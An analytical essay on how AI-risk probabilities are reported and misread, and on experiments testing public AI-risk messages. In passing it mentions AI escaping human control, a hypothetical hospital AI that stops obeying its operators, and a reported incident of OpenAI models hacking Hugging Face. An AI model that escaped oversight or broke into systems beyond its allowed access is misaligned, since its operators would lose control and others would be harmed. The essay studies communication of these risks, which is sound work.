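1. The questionnaire described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description, at that date, as the best match for what had happened. (LEAP is the panel's abbreviated name.)
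2. On average, the experts predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose rapid progress and 28 percent would choose slow progress.
3. In the white paper of November 10, 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario and a "28% chance" of one closest to the slow scenario. The Institute's online announcement left out the qualification "closest to".
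4. Readers who had compared the report with the questionnaire objected. By early December the Institute had changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

Asking what share of a panel will choose "rapid" can produce a different number from asking how likely rapid progress is. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent probability. The expert expects 90 percent of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 10 percent to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26 percent, but the most likely share is 10 percent. The expert could reasonably write down either number, though readers want to know the probability, which is 20 percent.

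The mistake can be larger than a few percentage points. Another expert might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23 percent of the panel to misjudge it as rapid. The original wording would have presented that 23 percent as the expert's own probability of rapid progress, which the expert had ruled out.

The Institute had a good reason to ask such a roundabout question, because it wants to score its forecasters. In 2030 it can count how many panellists choose each description, whereas people could argue forever about whether progress had really been rapid. It could also have asked for the plain probability, though that would have made the survey longer.

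Correcting the text could not fix the answers already given, which are probably a mixture of predicted shares and probabilities. One panellist admitted reading the question as asking for a probability, and nobody knows how many others did the same. The scenarios also complicate the answers. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, so a panellist who expected less than that had to treat "slow" as the closest match.

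This was only one of 18 questions, and the white paper's main conclusions do not depend on it. But the scenarios were among the findings most likely to interest a legislator, and a copy of the white paper on ETC Journal's website still has the uncorrected "23% chance".

### A median becomes a headcount

A similar slip occurred in the reporting of the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security practitioners. The full report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gives 33 percent as the median estimate of the probability of AI operating outside human control within ten years. The web page for the report turns that probability into a share of respondents, saying that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years".

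A reader of the web page would conclude that a third of the practitioners expected to lose control of AI. The report contains no such result. Half of the respondents put the probability at 33 percent or less, and about a quarter put it at 75 percent or more, so the share who thought a loss of control more likely than not must be between about a quarter and a half. A third is possible, but the match would be a coincidence.

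The web page also makes the group look more divided over loss of control than it was. Many who did not "expect" it still gave it a substantial probability, since 87 percent of all respondents put it at 10 percent or higher. An aide preparing a memo is more likely to read the web page than a report of about 90 pages.

Both errors confuse percentages of people with probabilities, which are also written as percentages. Writers could avoid most of this confusion by stating what each percentage refers to, as in "33 percent of respondents" or "a 33 percent probability". They could also give shares of people as counts, such as "37 of the 111 respondents", and use percentages only for probabilities.

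### What people hear in "unlikely"

Many organisations describe probabilities in words rather than numbers. Researchers who collected probabilistic forecasts from the US National Weather Service's tweets found that 99.9 percent used words instead of numbers. Words are easy to read and do not suggest more precision than the forecaster has, but different people attach different probabilities to the same word.

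The standard example of a vague estimate being misread is the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Brigadier General David Gray helped write an assessment for President Kennedy that gave the plan a "fair chance" of success. Gray meant odds of about three to one against, but others took the phrase as encouragement. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports that Gray later believed his imprecise language had contributed to the blunder, and suggests that a number might have prevented it. Perhaps it would have, but Kennedy had other reasons to go ahead, and people looking back on a failed operation have an interest in blaming how an assessment was worded.

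Calibrated language tries to remove ambiguity by assigning each term for likelihood a fixed range of probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "very likely" for 90 to 100 percent, "likely" for 66 to 100 percent, "unlikely" for 0 to 33 percent and "very unlikely" for 0 to 10 percent.

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand these terms as the panel intends. They gave people in 24 countries, working in 17 languages, sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each conveyed. Some participants saw only the words and could consult the panel's definitions, while others saw the numerical range printed next to the word.

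People who saw only the words placed them closer to 50 percent than the panel does, taking "very likely" to mean something less likely than intended and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. Across the countries, printing the range in the sentence brought their answers closer to the definitions and helped them tell the terms apart. An earlier experiment by Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that interpretations also varied with people's politics and views on climate change.

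A glossary at the back of a report on AI risk is therefore not enough. Calibrated words may also exaggerate small risks. If a writer calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" and means 2 percent, readers who take that to mean a probability nearer the middle of the scale will be more alarmed than the writer intended. The participants were members of the public reading about the climate, so the size of the effect on legislative staff reading about AI is uncertain. Still, including the numerical ranges takes so little effort that a writer who uses calibrated terms has little reason to leave them out.

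Describing a probability in words also suggests what to do about it. In the second of two experiments, Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the opposite. An expert who puts the probability at 10 percent could say either "It is unlikely that the system will escape control," which sounds like permission to proceed, or "There is some possibility that the system will escape control," which sounds like a warning. Experts who want to inform without persuading would do better to give the number, and those who want to recommend something can do so in a separate sentence.

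### Percentages, frequencies and "1 in X"

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) summarises research showing that people generally see a risk as smaller when it is given as a percentage ("a 5 percent chance") than as an expected frequency ("1 in 20 people will experience this"). They also see a risk as smaller when the same frequency is written with a smaller first number, so 1 in 20 seems safer than 5 in 100.

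People who have to supply a "1 in X" figure, with rare events as examples, give far lower estimates than people who supply a percentage. People who read a frequency, however, find it more worrying than the equivalent percentage. Both findings may have the same explanation. If 1 in 1,000 feels like a serious risk and 0.1 percent feels negligible, someone who wants to convey "possible but extremely unlikely" will need a much larger X to do so. A commenter on the Institute's tournament announcement proposed a similar explanation. It remains a conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that someone who gave an estimate in one format would still agree with it after it is converted to another.

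*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends frequencies for probabilities below 1 percent, where a percentage would need decimals. It advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with one another, because the denominators differ and a larger X means a smaller risk. A hurried reader may think that 1 in 50 is worse than 1 in 10. With a common denominator, as in 2 in 100 and 10 in 100, the larger risk is obvious. The paper also suggests giving several formats at once, such as a percentage followed by the number of people out of 100.

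That advice suits medicine better than AI. "Five out of every 100 patients" refers to real patients, whom a hospital can count. Nobody can count how many of 100 civilisations survived the arrival of advanced AI, because there is only one future to observe. A frequency is still a legitimate way to express a degree of belief, but the writer has to say what the hundred things are. "Ten out of 100 futures like this one" is a strange phrase, and whether it helps legislators would need to be tested.

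### "Five times as likely"

Dividing one risk by another gives the relative change, and subtracting one from the other gives the absolute change. A treatment that reduces the risk of a heart attack from 2 percent to 1 percent halves it in relative terms and lowers it by one percentage point in absolute terms.

A change in risk tends to sound more impressive in relative terms than in absolute terms. In *The framing effect of relative and absolute risk* (1993), David Malenka and colleagues asked 470 patients to choose between two equally effective medicines for a serious disease, one with its benefit described in relative terms and the other in absolute terms. About 57 percent chose the medicine with the relative figure, and about 15 percent chose the other. A later Cochrane review of 35 studies on ways of presenting health statistics found that people understood relative and absolute reductions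 about equally well, but perceived the relative ones as larger and found them more persuasive. Relative figures are therefore a poor choice for anyone who only wants to inform.

Relative figures are still useful for comparing expected harm. In the tournament, the experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. Karger told 80,000 Hours that a gap of less than three percentage points sounds minor, but that multiplying each probability by the harm of extinction gives results that differ roughly tenfold. The difference between 50 and 60 percent is larger in percentage points but would matter less in such a calculation. A policymaker who wants to keep the risk below a fixed limit, such as 1 percent, needs the absolute figures.

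Whether two groups seem to be converging can depend on whether the gap between them is expressed in percentage points or as a ratio. At the start of the tournament, the experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 6 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.5 percent. By the end, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The gap in percentage points shrank by more than half, from 5.5 to about 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to about 8. A report could describe the same debate as a partial success or as a failure, and Karger leans towards calling it a failure.

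### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Many experts fear that saying how uncertain a figure is will make them look incompetent. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested that fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in all. Participants read statements about subjects such as global warming and immigration. Some saw only a figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower.

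Readers noticed the uncertainty and regarded the figures as less certain. Their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A range such as "between 4 and 6 percent" had little effect on trust. This fits with Kerr and colleagues' finding that balanced messages did not reduce trust.

These experiments used measured statistics about the present or the past. An estimate of AI catastrophe rests on judgement, and its range may be so wide that readers wonder what the experts know. A senator who hears "between 0.1 and 20 percent" might think the speaker is honest but still find the estimate useless. The experiments give no reason to hide the range, but they cannot show how people react to such a wide one.

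Trust in a forecaster also depends on whether the predicted event occurs. Collins and Mandel tried to reproduce a finding that forecasters gain credibility by using numbers. They found this effect only when a forecaster had called an event improbable and it then occurred. When the improbable event did not occur, forecasters who had used words were more credible, and for events called probable, the format made no difference. Using numbers could therefore help an expert who gives a low probability to a cyberattack that then happens. The same advantage would not apply to forecasts of AI extinction, because nobody would be left to judge the forecaster if it occurred.

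People also have to distinguish an expert's uncertainty from disagreement among experts. A forecast of a quantity, such as how much electricity AI will use in 2030, can have a range that expresses one expert's uncertainty. A probability for a single event already includes that uncertainty, so a report only needs to add how much the experts disagree. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported a median probability of 60 percent that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81 percent and another quarter less than 30 percent. Anyone who saw only the median would have assumed that the experts agreed the outcome was slightly more likely than not.

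### One estimate in five versions

The panel's survey of May and June 2026 provides an example. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. With today's population, that would be more than 800 million deaths. The estimates were conditional, meaning that each holds only if a stated assumption is true. Under one assumption, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. Under the other, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

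The median expert's answers were:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 |

The estimates can be expressed as a ratio, as in "Rapid AI progress makes a global catastrophe five times as likely." This is close to the Institute's own heading, which gives a roughly fivefold increase. The ratio omits the starting risk, and five times 2 percent is a far greater danger than five times 0.002 percent. It also omits the date, which matters because the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. The wording also suggests that speed causes the increase, but a world with rapid progress may also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries, and experts may have had those in mind when they answered. The estimates therefore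 do not show that slowing AI down would remove four fifths of the risk.

The estimate can also be stated as a difference: "Rapid AI progress adds eight percentage points to the risk of a global catastrophe." Readers can then judge the size of the change, but not whether the risk goes from 2 to 10 percent or from 50 to 58. Like the ratio, this wording implies that rapid AI progress causes the increase. It also makes the 2030 figures look trivial because they differ by less than one point, although a 1 percent chance of more than 800 million deaths within four years would alarm most people.

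The comparison can be stated as a frequency: "In 10 out of 100 futures with rapid progress, AI causes a global catastrophe, compared with 2 out of 100 with slow progress." This shows both risk levels with the same denominator. But the catastrophe involves the death of more than 10 percent of humanity, so a hurried reader may take "10 out of 100" for the share of people who die instead of the chance that the catastrophe happens. The phrase also makes an opinion look like the result of counting.

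Calibrated verbal terms are too coarse for comparing small probabilities of enormous harms. On the climate panel's scale, "very unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 10 percent, so the sentence "A global catastrophe caused by AI is very unlikely" fits both scenarios and hides the fivefold difference between them. A writer could use "unlikely" for the rapid scenario, which is also correct because the ranges overlap, but few readers would guess that the change of wording stood for a fivefold difference in probability.

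A full statement of the estimate would read: "If AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert on the panel gives a 10 percent probability that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median is 2 percent. The middle half of the experts gave between A and B percent in the rapid-progress case and between C and D percent in the slow-progress case."

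The letters stand for figures that are not in the text of the Institute's post. These figures matter because the same median can come from a panel that broadly agrees or from one split between people who see almost no danger and people who see a great deal. The large gap between the concerned and sceptical groups in the Institute's adversarial collaboration suggests that the split may be wide.

The full statement still does not include the probability of either scenario. A senator who wanted a single figure for the overall risk would need a probability for each scenario, including the moderate one that the post leaves out. The panel's earlier 23 and 28 percent are predictions about what panellists will say, so using them as weights would repeat the error of 2025. The statement also omits that the experts might have given other numbers if the Institute had asked them for odds.

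At more than 80 words, the full statement is also too long for a headline or a hurried conversation. Somebody will shorten it, and the expert can do that better than an editor who has never seen the questionnaire. The short version should keep the event and the condition, because dropping either would change the claim. The exact definition of the scenarios can move to a second sentence. One possibility is "Experts put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10 percent if AI advances rapidly by 2030, and at 2 percent if it advances slowly." This sentence includes the harm, the date, the condition and both levels of risk, but not how far the experts disagreed.

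## Experiments with AI risk messages on the public

An accurate message about AI risk can leave readers indifferent or change their minds about something it doesn't mention, so researchers measure a message's effects by comparing people who read it with similar people who did not. Several studies of AI messages randomly assigned people to messages, which is the best way to get similar groups. Others surveyed a single group before and after it read something, or asked people which of several messages they preferred. Those designs support weaker conclusions.

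### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of extinction warnings have long complained that the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to bad scientific news by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies swamp the debate with future risks.

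Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public from those harms. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific in three samples: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

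One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read headlines about AI's immediate harms, a third read headlines about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

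The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. The rise on a ten-point scale in June was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, three or four of their 69 registered hypotheses would have passed the usual threshold by chance even if all of them were false.

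If extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of those harms. In May they seemed to lower one rating, the impact of immediate harms, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though the result narrowly missed significance after correction. In June the impact rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the published figures make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose in February and, less certainly, in June.

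A few extinction headlines probably do not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But people who rate each danger separately can rate them all highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and committees can hold only so many hearings. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether participants would support and sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article discusses only the ratings. A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, takes the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Kayser-Bril's accusation is about companies and regulators, so an experiment on people reading headlines can't settle it.

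In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms. Afterwards the readers took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a real change than no change, was about 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society and 37 for faith in safety testing. The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, and opinions about whether AI would replace workers hardly changed.

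Hou and colleagues tested whether these changes differed from zero, not whether they differed from changes in a comparison group. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so part of the drop may reflect the change in questions. The evidence for the result on society is stronger. In the main experiment, the other 718 participants read neutral descriptions of AI. Some descriptions used human terms, such as how a model "thinks", and others avoided them. The choice of terms made little or no difference to the readers' opinions.

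### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to lead with jobs and children, based partly on a message test they ran in the United States on October 20 and 21, 2025. The 1,063 participants saw 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They used a polling technique called maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four of the messages, picked at random, and the participant chose the most and the least compelling. Participants therefore couldn't call everything important, whereas those in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could. Each participant answered 15 questions and so saw each message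 about three times.

Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the results section it ranks last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Because the test had no group that saw no messages, it can't show whether any of the 18 messages made people more willing to act. It can only rank them, so jobs could have come first even if no message had worked, and existential risk could have come last even if all of them had. The test also didn't observe whether people signed or wrote anything. The researchers' own focus groups give a reason to doubt that messages about jobs would lead to political action, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics. Many thought it was up to them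 to retrain.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it lowered the theme's average. Without it the average was zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. A better sentence about extinction might likewise have raised that theme's average, though the researchers found that theme mattered more than style.

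A later poll supports their view that people can accept the danger and still give it low priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of these, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" goes too far, because a voter who cannot afford rent may care about extinction and still list housing and wages.

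### Do people turn away from thoughts of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues use terror management theory to explain part of why extinction messages performed poorly. According to the theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging more tightly to what they already believe. Someone who reads that AI will kill everyone would therefore briefly pay attention and then dismiss the claim. The researchers add that people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

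Their results don't fit the claim about death well. Weapons of mass destruction did better as a theme than inequality and mental health, which are far less deadly. When the focus groups discussed children, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the news had linked to chatbots. Web searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, when Raine's case was reported, so people were looking up a death rather than avoiding the subject.

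The researchers anticipate the objection that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though it depicted mass death. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it gives up much of the theory. If people will face mass death once they can picture it, then messages about AI extinction are less effective because people can't picture it.

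Hoes and Gilardi's results also count against a strong version of the theory, which predicts that readers will react defensively and dismiss the danger. Their extinction headlines instead raised readers' ratings of it. A defender of the theory could reply that Prolific paid the participants to read headlines they might have scrolled past at home. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these psychological mechanisms applies to AI.

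An experiment could separate death from unfamiliarity by varying each on its own:

| | Easy to picture | Hard to picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people die** | Terrorists use AI to start a pandemic | A superintelligent system kills everyone by unknown means |
| **Nobody dies** | AI takes over office jobs | People gradually hand decisions to machines and can't take them back |

If the subject of death puts people off, the pandemic message should do badly along with the superintelligence message. If unfamiliarity puts them off, the message about handing over decisions should do badly instead. Researchers would need to let participants skip messages and count how many did.

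### Early tests of fear and argument

The first studies in this field mostly tested whether a warning about extinction changes people's minds. Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, ran ten surveys of 50 people each for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about the risk, and estimated again. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, with larger increases after videos than after articles.

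The study had no control group, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the content. Some of it may be a demand effect, a change in answers caused by participants' beliefs about what the study is for, because people who have just watched a video about AI killing everyone can guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Georgiadis also counted any increase in the percentage as increased awareness, which assumes that a higher number is better.

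Small polls in 2024 showed that such changes are fragile. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven short arguments and answered again. The first poll listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while seven raised it. The main poll of 500 left out the counterarguments, and 20 percent of participants raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and the rest kept it the same. Estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average. A communicator who followed Blastland and colleagues' rule of offering balance might therefore see estimates fall.

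One of the eleven arguments was a control. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though it was among the least effective at raising their estimates of the risk. Evidently many people rate an argument as compelling without taking in what it is supposed to show. AI Impacts describes the polls as quick and informal, but the problem would not have shown up without such a control.

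The argument that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5 percent, did worst. A commenter pointed out that the median participant's initial estimate was 11 percent, so a reader who trusted the experts would have lowered their estimate. If so, this argument may have informed people best, despite its poor result.

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes a randomised experiment on 1,200 Americans, run for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups each read a different article on catastrophic AI risk, one written to be frightening, one hopeful and one a mixture of the two, while a control group read none. The frightening article raised both perceived risk and support for a proposed six-month pause in AI development the most. On a seven-point scale, 9 percent of its readers rated the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2 percent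 of the control group.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more, but the difference between the articles was not significant. This result doesn't support the claim, made in an automated summary posted under the write-up, that a hopeful appeal creates greater support for regulation. Johanna wrote only one article of each kind, so some other difference between them could explain the results. The hopeful one described promising efforts to reduce the risk, and its readers thought regulation would be more effective.

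That detail agrees with research on other hazards. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 127 papers which found that frightening messages generally work, and work better if they also tell people how to respond. A smoker can respond to a warning by quitting, but someone frightened by superintelligence has fewer options, which may be why believing that regulation works mattered in Johanna's data.

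### Warnings about health chatbots

In a preregistered experiment on a risk that people can do something about, Zhou and colleagues randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. The other four read cards describing specific risks of language models, either in general or in health. Half of these participants also read why the errors happen, for example because a model generates text by probability. Everyone then looked at the same five conversations about health between a user and ChatGPT.

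The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, or 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). Health-specific cards lowered it further. They made people less likely to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but did not affect the preference for chatbots as emotional company.

Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot, but they did not. Confidence was 3.97 in the group with the simple notice and 3.85 among the card readers, a difference that could be due to chance. Explaining the causes of errors made no difference to confidence either, which is discouraging for the mental models method. But people can be confident and still judge answers badly. The experiment didn't test whether participants could tell a good answer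 from a bad one, so it can't show whether lower trust improved their judgement or only made them more suspicious.

Card readers who knew more about AI were more confident than similar people who had seen only the notice. Card readers who knew less lost more trust and gained no confidence. So a warning may be most useful to people who already know something about AI.

### Stories about the reader's own life

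If people disregard dangers they can't picture, a writer can try to help them picture those dangers. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for each person individually. It asks about a person's circumstances, writes the opening of a story about an event that disrupts their life, and suggests continuations as they type. The researchers tested it in two preregistered experiments, neither of which was about AI risk.

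In the first experiment, 1,007 Americans took part. One group spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months for a specialist's appointment after cuts to science funding. Another read a story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, and a third used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, used the same design, but the topic was a cyberattack on satellites.

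| Effect of the personalised story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading a story on the subject | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with reading a story on the subject | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

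"Closeness" is how near a risk feels to one's own life. An effect of 0.36 puts the average writer above roughly 64 percent of those who read the ready-made story, if answers follow a bell curve. The effect on closeness was almost identical for both topics, while the effect on policy support varied a great deal. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that views on science funding are more partisan. They also changed the policy questions between the experiments, which makes the two columns harder to compare.

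The design doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. Participants who wrote about themselves were also writing a story rather than reading one, and their stories described a loss (a delayed appointment) rather than a success (a cured child). A group that used the system to write about a stranger's delayed appointment would have helped to show what the personal details contributed.

Applied to AI, the technique could involve asking a nurse to write about the day her hospital's AI system stopped obeying its operators. She would probably feel closer to the danger afterwards. But the story assumes the event happens, so it gives her no information about how likely it is, and its vividness may lead her to overestimate the likelihood. Stories seem better suited to showing what could go wrong. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) found that storytelling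 led its 45 participants to name a wider range of harms and benefits.

### A lecture hall and a focus group

Some of the most striking recent results come from the weakest study designs. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence would cause extinction. His host, Greg Kestin, presented counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an audience survey, so Soares co-wrote the study that measured the effect of his own talk.

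About 180 people attended, and 89 of them estimated, both before and after, the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

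The audience was self-selected. People who already put the danger at 50 percent are very unlike the public, and the event's title was likely to attract them. Before the lecture, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates asked in 2024. Those who stayed to complete the second survey may also have liked the talk more than those who left.

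Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if the event pushed estimates upward than if movements up and down were equally likely. This rules out chance, but they acknowledge that people who had just listened to a speaker for an hour may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. They also take the audience's greater confidence as a sign that beliefs really changed, but people feel more confident after hearing a good advocate whether or not the advocate is right. There was no control group, so a lecture by a sceptic would be a useful comparison.

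Engagious, a commercial research firm, held focus groups on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026, separately for conservative and liberal men and women. It used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving on to a real incident, then raising future catastrophes, and ending with specific regulations.

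The July script supported the catastrophe section with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced them with an account of how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and it reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident.

This fits the idea that people need a precedent before they take a danger seriously. But the summary doesn't include the number of participants or any scores, and the firm made other changes to the script at the same time, such as adding an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction. It tested the sections only in the order it recommends. The firm itself said the opposing script, which praised AI, was full of weak arguments.

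The July result could mean that conservatives distrusted the argument or that they distrusted the three men. In a survey described in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, voters judged unattributed quotations about AI from prominent people, shown in random order. Removing the names keeps the speakers' reputations out of the result. Showing the names to half of the voters would also measure how much those reputations matter.

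In these studies, strong and weak alike, participants gave nearly all their answers within minutes of the message. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such an effect lasted, but did not check whether it did here. Kestin and Soares could have emailed the audience a month later if they had collected addresses, but that would have removed the anonymity that made honest answers more likely.

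### Why the results seem to conflict

Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines raised readers' estimates of the danger from AI, but Trippenbach and colleagues' extinction messages came last among those they tested. Both results can be true of the same person, because she can come to see a danger as greater without changing what she would act on. For example, a bus driver who reads that AI might wipe out humanity might rate it as more capable of doing so than she would have an hour before. She might still pick a message about jobs as the one that would get her to write to her representative, and name prices and health care as the country's two biggest problems.

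Support for policy can also change independently of concern. In Johanna's experiment, the frightening article raised perceived risk the most but raised support for regulation no more than the hopeful one did. Participants in the July focus groups supported all six regulations that Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates who only want mandatory testing may not need to convince the public that AI could kill everyone.

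A message also doesn't have to be true to mobilise people. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 79 percent of the public worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of whole industries. The technology think tank ITIF, in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), accuses the firm of using a false claim about the scale of job losses and measuring how far it moved voters towards Democrats. ITIF favours the industry and its charge may be unfair, but a test that measures only how far a claim moves voters can't show whether the claim is true.

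The findings also differ in how often researchers have reproduced them:

| Finding | Repeated with new participants? |
|---|---|
| Extinction headlines make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe (Hoes and Gilardi) | Yes, by the same team |
| Extinction headlines do not reduce concern about present harms (Hoes and Gilardi) | Largely, though the May 2024 sample hinted at a reduction |
| Personalised stories make a policy risk feel closer (Ashkinaze and colleagues) | Yes, by the same team on another subject |
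| Personalised stories increase policy support (Ashkinaze and colleagues) | Only in part |
| Jobs and children mobilise better than extinction (Trippenbach and colleagues) | No |
| Frightening articles raise perceived risk more than hopeful ones (Johanna) | No |
| Risk cards lower trust in health chatbots (Zhou and colleagues) | No |

Across studies by different teams on different subjects, people who know little about the subject tend to change their minds more. This pattern appeared among the Harvard audience and in the experiment on science funding. When Field randomly assigned AI experts to read different pieces about AI, the readings had no clear effect.

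The evidence gives campaigners some support for opening with everyday harms, though it comes mainly from one sample of people questioned nine months before the Hugging Face incident became public. It gives little support to the stronger claim that mentioning extinction backfires. No experiment has yet randomly assigned people to receive a message that leads with jobs, a message that leads with extinction, or no message, and then counted how many wrote to their representatives.

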